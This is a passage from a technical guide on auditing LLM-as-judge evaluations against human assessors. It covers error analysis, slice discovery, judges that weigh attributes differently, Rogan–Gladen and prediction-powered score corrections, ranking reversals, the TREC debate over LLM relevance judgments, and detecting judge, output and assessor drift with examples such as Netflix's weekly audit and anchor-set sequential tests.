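Coding works best when a single fault accounts for most of the errors. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Kim (2026) studied systems that combine answers from several language models. A program accepted answers that matched the reference exactly, and an LLM judge graded the rest. Two human assessors regraded 60 of the judged answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 52 and settled the other eight afterwards.

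The judge agreed with the final human labels on 50 of the 60 answers (kappa 0.645). All ten errors were false fails, which these overall figures don't show. The judge passed none of the 34 answers that people rejected. The ten answers it wrongly failed were all responses to questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires facts from several sources. Each differed in wording from the reference, using a paraphrase, another name for the same thing, or an equivalent unit. This suggests specific repairs, such as a list of accepted names and a program that converts units.

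The error rate may not apply to the whole study because the sample is small and Kim drew 12 answers from each of five groups instead of sampling all answers at random. The judge passed none of the 34 rejected answers, but its true false-pass rate could still be as high as 8%. Coding the errors describes them but doesn't prove what caused them. Someone could test the cause by rewriting the ten answers in the reference's wording and running the judge again.

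The judge's explanations can suggest codes, but they need checking against the output. In the coffee-ordering study described earlier, the judge identified many faults in the cart but classified nearly all of them as brand voice problems.

### Searching for unplanned categories

An auditor may also let a program look for groups that nobody thought of. This is called slice discovery, a slice being a subset of the outputs with something in common. A typical method has four steps:

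1. Convert each output into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts have similar numbers.
2. Group outputs with similar embeddings.
3. Calculate the signed gap in each group and rank the groups by size of gap.
4. Have a person or a language model read the most extreme groups and describe what their members share.

A search for what drives a gap might find, for example, that the judge is strict towards stories in dialect. Simpler programs search combinations of recorded features, such as long answers without headings. Maia Polo and colleagues list discovering relevant features automatically as future work for Bridge.

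An automatic search makes the false alarms described earlier much more likely. Suppose a judge has no real gap anywhere and disagrees with people on 20% of outputs. If a program divides 400 outputs into 40 groups of ten, the group where the judge looks most lenient will on average show a gap of about +30 points. Someone who reads those ten outputs will probably find a plausible description for them. Corrections for multiple tests don't fully solve the problem, because it is often unclear how many groupings the program considered. Even when a gap is real, the search tends to select groups in which chance has exaggerated it.

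A discovered slice therefore needs a written definition and fresh data, like any category added after grading. Setting aside half of the original sample takes less work than collecting new outputs, but it often leaves too few examples. If a slice covers 5% of 400 outputs, the reserved half contains only about ten examples from it.

The new sample also tests whether the description is accurate. If a program groups stories because they are long, but a language model labels them "melancholy", new melancholy stories of ordinary length will not show the gap.

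### Perception and weighting

A judge and an assessor may notice the same qualities in an answer and still reach different verdicts because they weigh those qualities differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility with 21 LLM judges and 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources. Each judge chose the better response in each pair and, in separate runs, decided which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity and factual accuracy.

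Cao and colleagues excluded two judges from the main comparison because the order of the responses affected their judgments too much. Any two of the remaining 19 judges agreed, on average, on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner and 85.9% when they chose different winners. For one pair of replies about home workouts, the judges split eight to eleven on which was better. Yet all 19 rated the second reply more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the first more insightful.

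These averages somewhat overstate agreement between the judges, because they include only attributes on which both judges gave the same answer in both orders of presentation. Agreement also varied widely between attributes. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct. Differences in perception therefore remain a major source of disagreement where correctness matters.

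To look at weighting directly, Cao and colleagues selected cases in which two judges agreed on every attribute they could compare, with at least 20 per case. The judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, though attributes outside the comparison may explain some of these cases. Regressing each judge's choices on its attribute judgments also produced weights that were stable across different halves of the data but differed considerably between judges. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

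Most of this evidence compares LLM judges with one another. A small human study found the same pattern: seven people agreed on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute comparisons. But it used 21 hand-picked cases and asked about only two or three attributes in each, so it is weak evidence about how people differ from LLM judges.

An auditor can ask both the judge and the assessors for a verdict on each rubric criterion as well as an overall verdict. This helps show whether they weigh the criteria differently or disagree about whether a response meets them. Suppose they agree that a story is original but strays from the prompt, and only the judge fails it. The judge has weighed the two criteria differently, and the team needs to decide how much each should count. If the assessors rate the story as original and the judge doesn't, changing the weights won't help, and the team needs a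 clearer definition of originality, some examples or a different judge.

When weighting is the problem, the team can keep the judge's verdicts on the criteria and calculate the overall verdict from them, using weights fitted to human labels. Cao and colleagues did this with the reference labels in their 17 sources, though some of those labels came from AI systems or benchmarks instead of people. Average agreement on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Putting the most important attributes into the judge's prompt also helped, but usually less, because the judge still set their weights. With 32 labels per source, two of the four judges tested did slightly worse than with no adjustment, but all four improved with 256.

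The remaining disagreement is large, as expected if judges also differ over what is correct. So for the invented medical advice, an auditor should first check whether the judge identifies the dangerous answers, because no choice of weights can correct a fault it does not detect.

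## Working out what the gaps do to scores and rankings

Suppose the team behind the invented assistant is considering a new system. The judge grades 2,000 of the new system's medical answers and passes 85%, compared with 76% for the current assistant. The audit showed that this judge passes almost half of the bad medical answers, so people would probably pass fewer than 85%. The audit's error rates can help estimate the share that people would pass.

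### Correcting a score with the judge's error rates

The relation between the two pass rates in the first section follows from the law of total probability, because the judge's passes consist of good answers and bad ones:

p = q₁ × θ + (1 − q₀) × (1 − θ)

Here p is the judge's pass rate, θ is the human pass rate, q₁ is the judge's sensitivity and q₀ is its specificity. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

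Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. With the judge's medical sensitivity of 0.967 and specificity of 0.55, the new system's corrected score is (0.85 + 0.55 − 1) / 0.517, or about 77%.

The uncertainty in this figure comes from the judged answers and from both error rates:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

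The judge graded n = 2,000 answers from the new system. Its error rates come from a calibration set, here the medical audit sample, with m₀ = 40 answers that humans failed and m₁ = 60 that they passed. The 95% interval for the system's score is roughly 67% to 87%. A version that Lee and colleagues recommend for small samples gives 68% to 90%. Both intervals include the judge's own figure of 85%, so a lower score is likely but not established.

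Having the LLM judge more answers would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels. To reduce the margin from 10 points to 5, the team would need about 580 human labels.

Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 calibration items, half of them marked as fails by humans, give an interval less than 10 points wide. Their example is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that passes 30% of a very large test set. This case is unusually easy because such a judge would pass 30% even if every answer were bad, so the corrected score is zero and the interval is cut off at zero. Even so, their formula gives a width of about 13 points for 200 items, which would rise to 21 points if the judge passed 50%.

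### Why the error rates must match the category

An auditor who had only the pooled results would use a sensitivity of 250 / 277, or 0.903, and a specificity of 93 / 123, or 0.756. The corrected score would then be

(0.85 + 0.756 − 1) / (0.903 + 0.756 − 1) = 0.92

Using the pooled rates moves the score in the wrong direction. Most of the pooled false fails are stories, so the pooled rates imply that the judge rejects about one good medical answer in ten, when it rejects one in thirty. They also understate how many bad medical answers it passes. The larger pooled sample makes the result look more precise, but its interval of 87% to 98% excludes the better estimate of 77%.

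To get an overall score, the auditor can correct each category separately and then weight the results by traffic. Lee and colleagues suggest the same procedure for other features that affect a judge, such as response length.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another correction, prediction-powered inference (PPI), does not use sensitivity or specificity:

corrected score = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labelled outputs

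The second term is the negative of the signed gap. It also works for graded scores, for which the Rogan–Gladen formula has no direct equivalent.

With the labels from the old assistant, PPI gives 85 − 16, or 69%, with an interval of 61% to 77%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is 8 points higher because it assumes that the judge's error rates carry over to the new system, while PPI assumes that the 16-point gap does. If the error rates are the same, people would pass 77% of the new answers and the gap would be about 8 points. Lee and colleagues confirm in simulations that when only the human pass rate changes, PPI becomes biased and Rogan–Gladen does not.

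That advantage disappears when people label a random sample of the new system's own answers. PPI is then unbiased however poor the judge is, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples it is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also examine a tuned version called PPI++:

corrected score = human average on the labelled outputs + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled outputs − judge's average on the labelled outputs)

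The weight λ depends on how well the judge predicts human verdicts. If the judge doesn't predict them at all, λ is zero and the result is the human average.

Suppose people grade another 100 of the new system's medical answers. They and the judge both pass 74, the judge alone passes 10, people alone pass 3, and both fail 13. The methods then give:

| Method | Estimated human pass rate | 95% margin (points) |
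|---|---|---|
| The 100 human verdicts alone | 77% | ±8.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 79% | ±10.8 |
| PPI | 78% | ±7.1 |
| PPI++ | 78% | ±6.7 |

Rogan–Gladen is less precise here than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues show that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, their method can be more precise than the same number of human labels alone only if both rates exceed about 85%. At 90%, it is more precise when the human pass rate is between 17% and 83%.

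Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They treated a random 10% of the choices (41 to 49 per comparison) as labelled, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++. However, the human labels alone give an interval only about 24 to 26 points wide under the standard formula, so these weak judges added little or nothing.

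### Do error rates carry over to a new system?

A team that wants to avoid labelling each new system has to reuse error rates from an earlier one. Neither Lee and colleagues' tests on Chatbot Arena nor those by Chen and colleagues show whether this is safe, because both took the calibration labels for each comparison from that same comparison.

Jain and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore (NUS), tested the assumption more directly. Fourteen LLMs wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each then judged the feedback from all 14. People had graded the feedback from six of the models, and labelling the feedback from five of these took about 200 hours. If a judge recognises 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback, the rates given in the first section, the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula is 0.21, so a one-point error in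 the judge's pass rate becomes an error of almost five points in the corrected score.

Jain and colleagues therefore used all the judges together. Their regression has 42 unknowns: each model's true pass rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. It looks for the values that best fit the 196 observed pass rates (14 models graded by 14 judges) while staying close to the available human labels. It models each observed rate with the total-probability equation above, keeping each judge's error rates the same for every model.

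Without human labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model, it matched the best voting method, whose largest error was 2.8 points. With labels for five models, the reported error fell to 1.2 points.

This last comparison is less impressive than it looks. When five of the six labelled models are used for calibration, only one is left to predict, so the 1.2 appears to be an average of six errors, while the 2.8 is the largest of six. The models were also similar: people passed 92.8% to 95.4% of the feedback from five of them. Predicting each model's score as the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The study therefore supports applying error rates measured on some systems to similar ones, but provides little evidence about a system that is much better or fails in new ways.

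Other evidence suggests that error rates do vary between systems. The judges in *CulturalRiddles* were more lenient towards the strongest models. In Chen and colleagues' calibration samples, GPT-4o-mini's specificity was 0.74 when Claude's opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 when it was Qwen3-235B. Each figure is based on roughly 25 choices, so the 30-point difference has a margin of error of about 26 points.

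If the new system's bad medical answers were more polished and the judge caught only 35% of them instead of 55%, the invented corrected score would be 63% instead of 77%. Labelling 100 new answers might not reveal the change, because only about 37 would be bad and the 20-point drop in specificity would have a margin of error of about 22 points. But a team with those 100 labels can use PPI++ on them and no longer needs the old error rates.

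Borrowed error rates are most defensible for a new version of the same assistant, answering the same kinds of question, with an unchanged judge and rubric. They are unsuitable if developers trained or tuned the new system on the judge's verdicts, because its remaining errors are likely to be ones the judge misses. Error rates from an adversarial set are also unsuitable, because they describe answers chosen to be difficult. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the judge barely distinguishes good answers from bad, and no correction based on its verdicts will be precise.

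### When disagreement changes a ranking

A team choosing between two systems may not need accurate scores if the judge puts the systems in the right order. The judge's comparison differs from the human one as follows:

difference in judge's pass rates = difference in human pass rates + difference in signed gaps

The judge reverses the ranking when it favours the worse system by more than the true difference between the two. Suppose people pass 75% of system A's medical answers and 70% of system B's. If the judge has the usual medical error rates for A but catches only 40% of B's bad answers, it passes 84% of A's answers and 86% of B's.

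If the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, and its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, it ranks the systems in the same order as people do, apart from sampling error. But the difference between their scores shrinks. Two systems that people rate at 60% and 70% on medical advice would be only 5 points apart according to the invented judge. Detecting that difference takes nearly three times as many answers per system as detecting the 10-point difference with human verdicts.

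This shrinkage can reverse a ranking across categories even if the judge treats every system alike. The invented judge registers about 65% of any true difference on creative writing and 52% on medical advice. Suppose a new version improves by 12 points on medical advice and gets 10 points worse on creative writing. If the two categories count equally, people would score the new version higher overall, but the judge would record a gain of 6.2 points and a loss of 6.5, and score the old one slightly higher.

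### Search engines and the dispute over LLM judges

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have examined this problem for decades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where teams submit ranked lists of documents for a set of search topics. Assessors decide which documents are relevant, and the organisers use those judgments to score the systems.

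Assessors often disagree about relevance, but Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, found that different sets of judgments produced very highly correlated system rankings. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) traces similar findings back to 1968, although few studies have examined the question.

Some sets of judgments can still rank systems badly. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes a 2001 experiment in which Soboroff and two colleagues labelled randomly chosen documents from the submitted lists as relevant. The best systems then looked like the worst. Many systems tend to find the same relevant documents, and with random labels, systems scored higher for returning what others returned. The best systems scored poorly because they found relevant documents that others missed.

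An LLM judge may also distort rankings more than a group of people with the same error rate. At TREC, one assessor's biases affect only the topics that person judges. When a single LLM judges every topic, any advantage its biases give a system will not average out across topics.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared human and LLM judgments at TREC 2024. The LLM judge, UMBRELA, used GPT-4o to grade passages from 0 to 3. The comparison covered 77 submissions (called runs) from 19 teams on the 27 topics that people had judged in full. UMBRELA was more lenient than the human assessors, rating 33% of the passages irrelevant, compared with their 52%.

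The two sets of judgments still ranked the runs similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Tau is the share of pairs of runs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, so the two rankings disagreed on about one pair in 18. This agreement depended on averaging over topics, since the mean tau for single topics was only 0.55. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that LLM judgments could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well whole runs perform.

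Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, finding that the high correlation between LLM and human rankings came partly from weak runs that any method could identify. Among the top 20 runs, tau was 0.51, so the two rankings ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. Researchers who claim a new method is the best need reliable comparisons at the top of the ranking.

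This is a serious objection, but it does not show that the LLM judge is worse than a second human assessor. Similar runs are hard to separate with any judgments, and with only 27 topics, chance can have a large effect on their order. Neither study compared two sets of human judgments on these topics, so nobody knows what tau a second human assessor would have reached among the top 20.

Clarke and Dietz also showed what happens when a system uses the same kind of judgment as its evaluator. A team from Clarke's university had submitted a run that used GPT-4o's relevance judgments to order its results. The run ranked fifth on UMBRELA's judgments and 28th on human ones. Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team reordered its results using UMBRELA's labels. Tau between the UMBRELA and human rankings fell to 0.44 among the top 20 systems and was −0.40 among the top five. Twelve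 systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's judgments but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human ones.

The simulation is an extreme case because the systems had the exact labels that the evaluation used. The reordering also improved the systems' scores on human judgments. UMBRELA was therefore useful for building a search system, which makes it a poor test of systems that contain it.

Soboroff, who also co-wrote the Upadhyay study, objects on more general grounds. Search systems and judges both decide whether a document is relevant, so using an LLM's judgments as the answer key makes that LLM the best possible performer. A system that is right where the LLM is wrong loses points. He acknowledges that the same argument applies to a human answer key, but human performance is the standard search systems are supposed to meet.

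Later work has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) still lists bias, prompt sensitivity and circular evaluation as unsolved problems. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026) compared automatic and human rankings of systems that help people assess the news. Tau was 0.68 for one set of 33 runs and 0.87 for another set of 26.

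Whether an LLM judge is usable for ranking systems also depends on the measure. On a Brazilian Portuguese dataset, *NormasTCU* (2026) found an LLM judge usable with measures that give more credit to relevant documents near the top of the list, but inadequate with measures that only count the relevant documents in the first ten results. *NormasTCU* also suggests that LLM judgments may be a stable basis for ranking when a project can afford only one human assessor.

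Agreement between several LLM judges does not prove that their ranking is right. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three judges score 32 models. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for single outputs had an average correlation of only 0.72. The judges could all favour certain models and still produce nearly the same ranking.

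An auditor can check a ranking by calculating the signed gap for each system in each category, especially for the leading systems. If the gaps differ by less than the systems' scores do, even after allowing for sampling error, the order is probably safe.

### Choosing a remedy

The right response to a gap depends on its cause and on how the team uses the verdicts. The team can correct the score, revise the rubric, change the judge, or have people grade the category. In the invented audit, factual questions and code need no action because their gaps are within the 10-point tolerance.

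A correction is the remedy that takes the least work, and it can be enough when the team only needs an average, such as a monthly pass rate. It does not change any individual verdict. If the corrected 77% is right, about 200 of the 1,700 medical answers that the judge passed are bad, but the correction does not identify them. A team that uses the judge to decide which answers reach users therefore needs a different remedy.

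Revising the rubric makes sense when the judge and the assessors understood it differently. If the judge fails long stories because the rubric asks for "concise" writing, the team could state that the length requirement applies only to factual answers. If the revision changes what counts as a good answer, people also have to grade the outputs again, because the old reference labels no longer apply.

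A clearer rubric won't help a judge that cannot recognise a dangerous dose. The team can then try another model, but a generally stronger model may not be a better judge. In the NUS study, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but recognised the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%. Whether this makes it a better judge depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

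Another option is to combine judges, but Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote still caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid raised this to 30.9%, while accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. The improvement is limited because more than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges. Missing verdicts also made majority voting less accurate. About 9.7% of verdicts were missing at first, and reducing this to 3.5% by repairing the data cut the method's largest error from 14.8 points to 4.8.

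When errors would be serious and no available judge is good enough, people should grade the category. For the invented medical advice, this is the safest choice until the team finds a better judge. Clinicians could save some work by grading only the answers that the judge passes, since people agreed with 22 of its 24 fails. With the new system, this would save only 15% of the grading, because the judge passes so many answers. At TREC, having UMBRELA discard passages it labeled irrelevant cut the assessors' work by about 40%. Either shortcut leaves the judge's false fails uncorrected, so the team should still send some failed answers to people.

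After changing the judge, its prompt or the rubric, the team needs fresh items to measure the new gap. Suppose it tries ten prompts on the same 100 medical answers, and each prompt would agree with people 80% of the time in the long run. If the prompts' errors were unrelated, the best of the ten would score about 86% by luck. Real prompts share many of their errors, so the effect would be smaller, but the winning score would still be too high. The NUS study's threshold of four judges has the same weakness, because the researchers chose it using the same six labelled models on which they reported its error.

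The team can develop the revision on the original audit items, then test it on a new random sample from each affected category. The team should also recheck the categories that had no gap, since an instruction that makes the judge stricter on medical advice could make it too strict on factual questions.

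## Repeating the audit and detecting change

An audit describes one judge, one batch of outputs and one group of assessors, and all three can change. Suppose people grade 100 new medical answers from the invented assistant six months after the first audit. The judge passes 12 answers that people fail, and people pass 4 that the judge fails, so the signed gap is +8 percentage points, down from +16. The team can't conclude from this alone that the judge has improved, because the difference may come from the new answers or a change in assessors.

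The two audits used different answers, so the uncertainty in the change combines the standard errors of both gaps:

standard error of the change = √(4.2² + 3.9²) = 5.7 points

The measured gap fell by 8 points, with a 95% interval of about −3 to +19. The true gap may have disappeared or grown by 3 points, so the new audit does not show an improvement. Adding answers only to the new audit would not resolve this uncertainty, because the first audit's margin of error is slightly over 8 points. The team would need about 400 medical answers in each audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 8-point fall.

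### Three explanations for one change

Even a real fall in the gap does not prove that the judge changed. The assistant may have improved, which shrinks the gap because the judge has fewer bad answers to pass. The assessors may also have become more lenient, perhaps because a new clinician joined the panel.

The auditor can separate these explanations by regrading old answers:

| What changed | Current judge regrades old answers | Current assessors regrade old answers | Judge and assessors grade new answers |
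|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Verdicts shift | No shift | Gap usually shifts |
| The outputs | No shift | No shift | Pass rates or error rates shift, and the gap may too |
| The human standard | No shift | Verdicts shift | Gap usually shifts |

A "shift" here means a change larger than the ordinary variation between two gradings by the same judge or person. Several changes can also happen at once and partly cancel, so a steady gap on new answers doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

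### When the judge changes

A new model version can grade more strictly or more leniently than the old one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions as essay graders. In all five pairs, severity shifted by more than chance would explain. The size and direction of the shift varied even within one model family, so a team cannot predict it from earlier updates.

Newer versions are not reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) made 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases of a model. After correction for multiple tests, only two differences were significant, both between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that newer models were not consistently better at judging search results, and that the effect of an update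 could depend on the judging framework.

When a team replaces its judge, the most precise check is to have the new judge regrade the old answers. If the new judge reverses ten verdicts on the original 100 medical answers, nine from pass to fail and one from fail to pass, the gap on those answers falls by 8 points, with an interval of 2 to 14. This interval is much narrower than the one above because both judges are compared with the same human labels on the same answers. The check is fair only if the team did not use those answers to develop the new judge.

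Providers can also change a hosted model without notice. *LLM Judges as Raters* repeatedly ran fixed test items at the model's least random setting and detected within hours that the provider had restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4. A slight change in severity is much harder to notice than a loss of access, and detecting it requires more items and a statistical test.

### When the outputs change

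A judge's agreement with people can fall even when the judge stays the same. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on older models' responses performed poorly on responses from newer, stronger models and on new questions.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied this kind of drift with streams of 500 turns from German and English shopping conversations. Each turn had an average human score from 1 to 5. They periodically re-tuned the judge's prompt on past turns, including after items 163 and 265, and arranged for the distribution of human scores to change abruptly after item 214. The judge and its prompt were therefore identical just before and just after the shift. The table gives the average error, in points on the five-point scale, for streams that began with low-scoring turns:

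| Judge and tuning method | Before the shift (164–214) | After the shift (215–265) | After the next re-tuning (266–417) | End (418–500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rewritten rubric | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, revised instructions and examples | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 4, rewritten rubric | 0.34 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, selected examples | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

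The judges with rewritten rubrics were the most accurate in the table before the shift and the least accurate after it. Harder turns alone don't explain this, because the published improvement figures imply that GPT-5.4-nano's error with its untuned prompt fell from about 0.85 to 0.6. Kleinkop and colleagues consider it plausible, but not established, that the rewritten rubrics had become too specialised to the earlier turns.

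They also tried re-tuning when errors rose instead of on a schedule. With GPT-5.4-nano and a rewritten rubric, re-tuning whenever the average error over the last 20 turns reached 0.4 gave an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 for the schedule. A slower trigger, which averaged the error over 50 turns and used a threshold of 0.6, gave 0.56.

These results are hard to apply directly because the experiment immediately supplied a human score for every turn. A team that has people score one output in 100 would need 2,000 outputs to collect 20 human scores.

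### When the human standard changes

People can become stricter without anyone revising the rubric. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on pairs of responses from unchanged models. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Anyone who tracked each model separately would have concluded that 17 had become worse. Subtracting the monthly change among pairs without that model cut the average rise to 0.19 points a month.

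The correction removes any change the comparisons share, which could include harder questions as well as stricter voters. Regrading old answers avoids this ambiguity because the questions stay the same. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate a control idea in two waves and used the change in its rating to correct for shifting standards, but a single idea can't show whether standards shifted equally for all kinds of ideas. If assessors regraded 30 old answers in each of the four invented categories and changed 10% of the verdicts, the margin of error on the overall shift would be about 6 points.

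*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes "criteria drift", in which people revise their criteria as they grade outputs and see new kinds of behaviour. A major change to the assistant can therefore change the standard for the audit, so an auditor should then check the assessors as well as the judge.

### Netflix's weekly audit

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeated audit at Netflix. A generator writes short explanations of why the service recommends a title, and LLM judges check them against three pass/fail criteria. If an explanation fails, the generator revises it using the judge's reason. After three unsuccessful revisions, the system drops it.

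Each week, Netflix draws a sample of about 300 explanations, stratified by the judge's decision: served without revision, served after revision, or dropped. The sample favours newer titles, and the stratification stays the same so that weeks are comparable. At least three assessors grade each explanation, and their majority verdict is the reference label.

Netflix then calculates the judge's specificity, its sensitivity, and how often it rejects a bad explanation for the same reason as people. It calculates the same measures for each assessor against the majority label. The judge passes the audit if, on every measure,

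judge's result ≥ assessors' average − 2 × standard deviation of the assessors' results

Netflix applies the rule to the whole sample and separately to newly added titles, where changes in the catalogue appear first. An alert would trigger re-tuning of the judge's rubric, and a person would review the new version before its release. Neither check raised an alert during a five-week trial with tens of millions of members, so Netflix has not yet used the re-tuning procedure in live service.

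One objection to the rule is that it is easier to satisfy when the assessors' catch rates vary more. If three assessors catch 92%, 90% and 88% of the bad explanations, the standard deviation is 2 points and the judge must catch at least 86%. If they catch 95%, 85% and 75%, the standard deviation is 10 points and the judge must catch only 65%.

Kong and colleagues intend the band to widen in difficult weeks, so that the judge is not penalised for items that people also find hard. But the standard deviation measures how much assessors differ, not how hard the items are. A hard sample that lowered every assessor's result equally would not widen the band, while one careless assessor could widen it in an easy week. With three assessors, chance can also make the estimated standard deviation a sixth of its true value or nearly double it.

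The rule puts the judge at a disadvantage because only the assessors' votes count toward the majority label. Even so, a safer version would add a fixed minimum, such as 80% specificity, and a separate alert for rising disagreement among assessors.

No alert fired, but people who read the sampled explanations repeatedly found faults. Some verdicts depended on how confidently an explanation was phrased. Comparisons between stand-up specials could rely on shared tags and overlook very different cultural contexts. Other explanations met every required criterion but were confusing or oddly framed.

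The metrics could easily miss these faults. Stand-up comedy may contribute only a few items to a sample of 300, and the judge and assessors can agree that a confusing explanation meets the written criteria. When a fault recurs, Netflix deliberately changes the human standard by revising the guidelines, then re-tunes the judge to match.

### Anchor sets and sequential tests

Kong and colleagues treat a sustained fall in the pass rate for first drafts as a sign that the generator has become worse, but a stricter judge would produce the same fall. Li's method in *Who Drifted* distinguishes the two cases with an anchor set, a fixed set of outputs and their original human labels. The current judge regrades these outputs at intervals. Changes in the generator cannot affect them, so any shift in their scores must come from the judge.

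The test works as follows:

1. Before monitoring begins, set aside the anchors. Li's main tests used 200.
2. Have the judge score every anchor, and record its average score minus the human average. This baseline gap need not be zero, since a judge that remains equally lenient has not drifted.
3. After every fifth new output, have the current judge rescore one randomly chosen anchor.
4. Bet imaginary money on a change in the gap, starting with one unit. To test for a stricter judge, multiply the money after each rescoring by 1 + stake × (baseline gap − current gap), with both gaps rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Make the opposite bet to test for leniency, and repeat both for each rubric criterion.
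5. Raise an alarm when any bet reaches 2 × number of criteria / accepted false-alarm rate. With five criteria and a 10% rate, the threshold is 100.

If the judge has not changed, each bet is fair, and its expected value stays at one unit. A fair bet has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units, so the chance of any false alarm across ten bets is at most 10%, no matter how often the team checks.

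If the judge's scores fall by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap falls by 0.05, so with a stake of 1 the money grows by about 5% per rescoring. If the scores had no random variation, the money would pass 100 after 95 rescorings, or 475 new outputs.

A second monitor tracks the judge's scores on new outputs to detect a fall in quality. If it raises an alarm and the anchor test does not, the method attributes the change to the system. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of outputs afterwards (the guard window), the method attributes the change to the judge.

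Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 outputs from two datasets, HelpSteer2 and TL;DR, with 60 runs for each condition. After 300 outputs, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, which raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares three ways of testing the same anchor scores:

| Method | False alarms, HelpSteer2 / TL;DR | Version change detected, HelpSteer2 / TL;DR |
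|---|---|---|
| Li's sequential test | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% |
| Repeated z-test at the 5% level | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley test, calibrated in advance | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% |

The z-test runs after every rescoring, and each run is another chance of a false alarm. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the HelpSteer2 streams in which nothing changed. The Page–Hinkley test, a classical method for detecting change, kept false alarms low but missed most of the version changes.

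Li also reports that the sequential test detected the HelpSteer2 version change in 60 of 60 runs. The table lists 97%, probably because two of those alarms came before the change. Detection was slow, with a median delay of 498 outputs. When Li used only 50 anchors and rescored one after every 20 outputs, the test detected the change in 7% of runs.

The method never attributed the version change to the system, partly because the new judge was more lenient and the second monitor detects only falling scores. Li therefore also tested a stricter prompt, which lowered most HelpSteer2 scores. With a guard window of 300 outputs, the method's verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 runs, compared with 91 when the window was 50. In half of those runs the system had also become worse, and "judge" still counts as the correct verdict there, so a team that gets this verdict still needs to check its system.

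### What a pooled monitor and old anchors miss

A monitor that combines all categories can miss a change in one of them. In one of Li's tests, output quality fell only in the helpfulness of creative writing. A monitor that pooled six topics never detected the milder version of this drop, even when the strong judge scored 30% of outputs. A monitor that tested each topic separately detected it in 72% of runs.

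The pooled monitor failed because stable topics diluted the change. If creative writing makes up a sixth of the outputs, a fall of 0.24 there lowers the overall average by only 0.04. Li's topic monitor ignores falls of up to 0.05 to allow for errors in its baseline, and a pooled monitor with the same allowance would also ignore the 0.04 fall.

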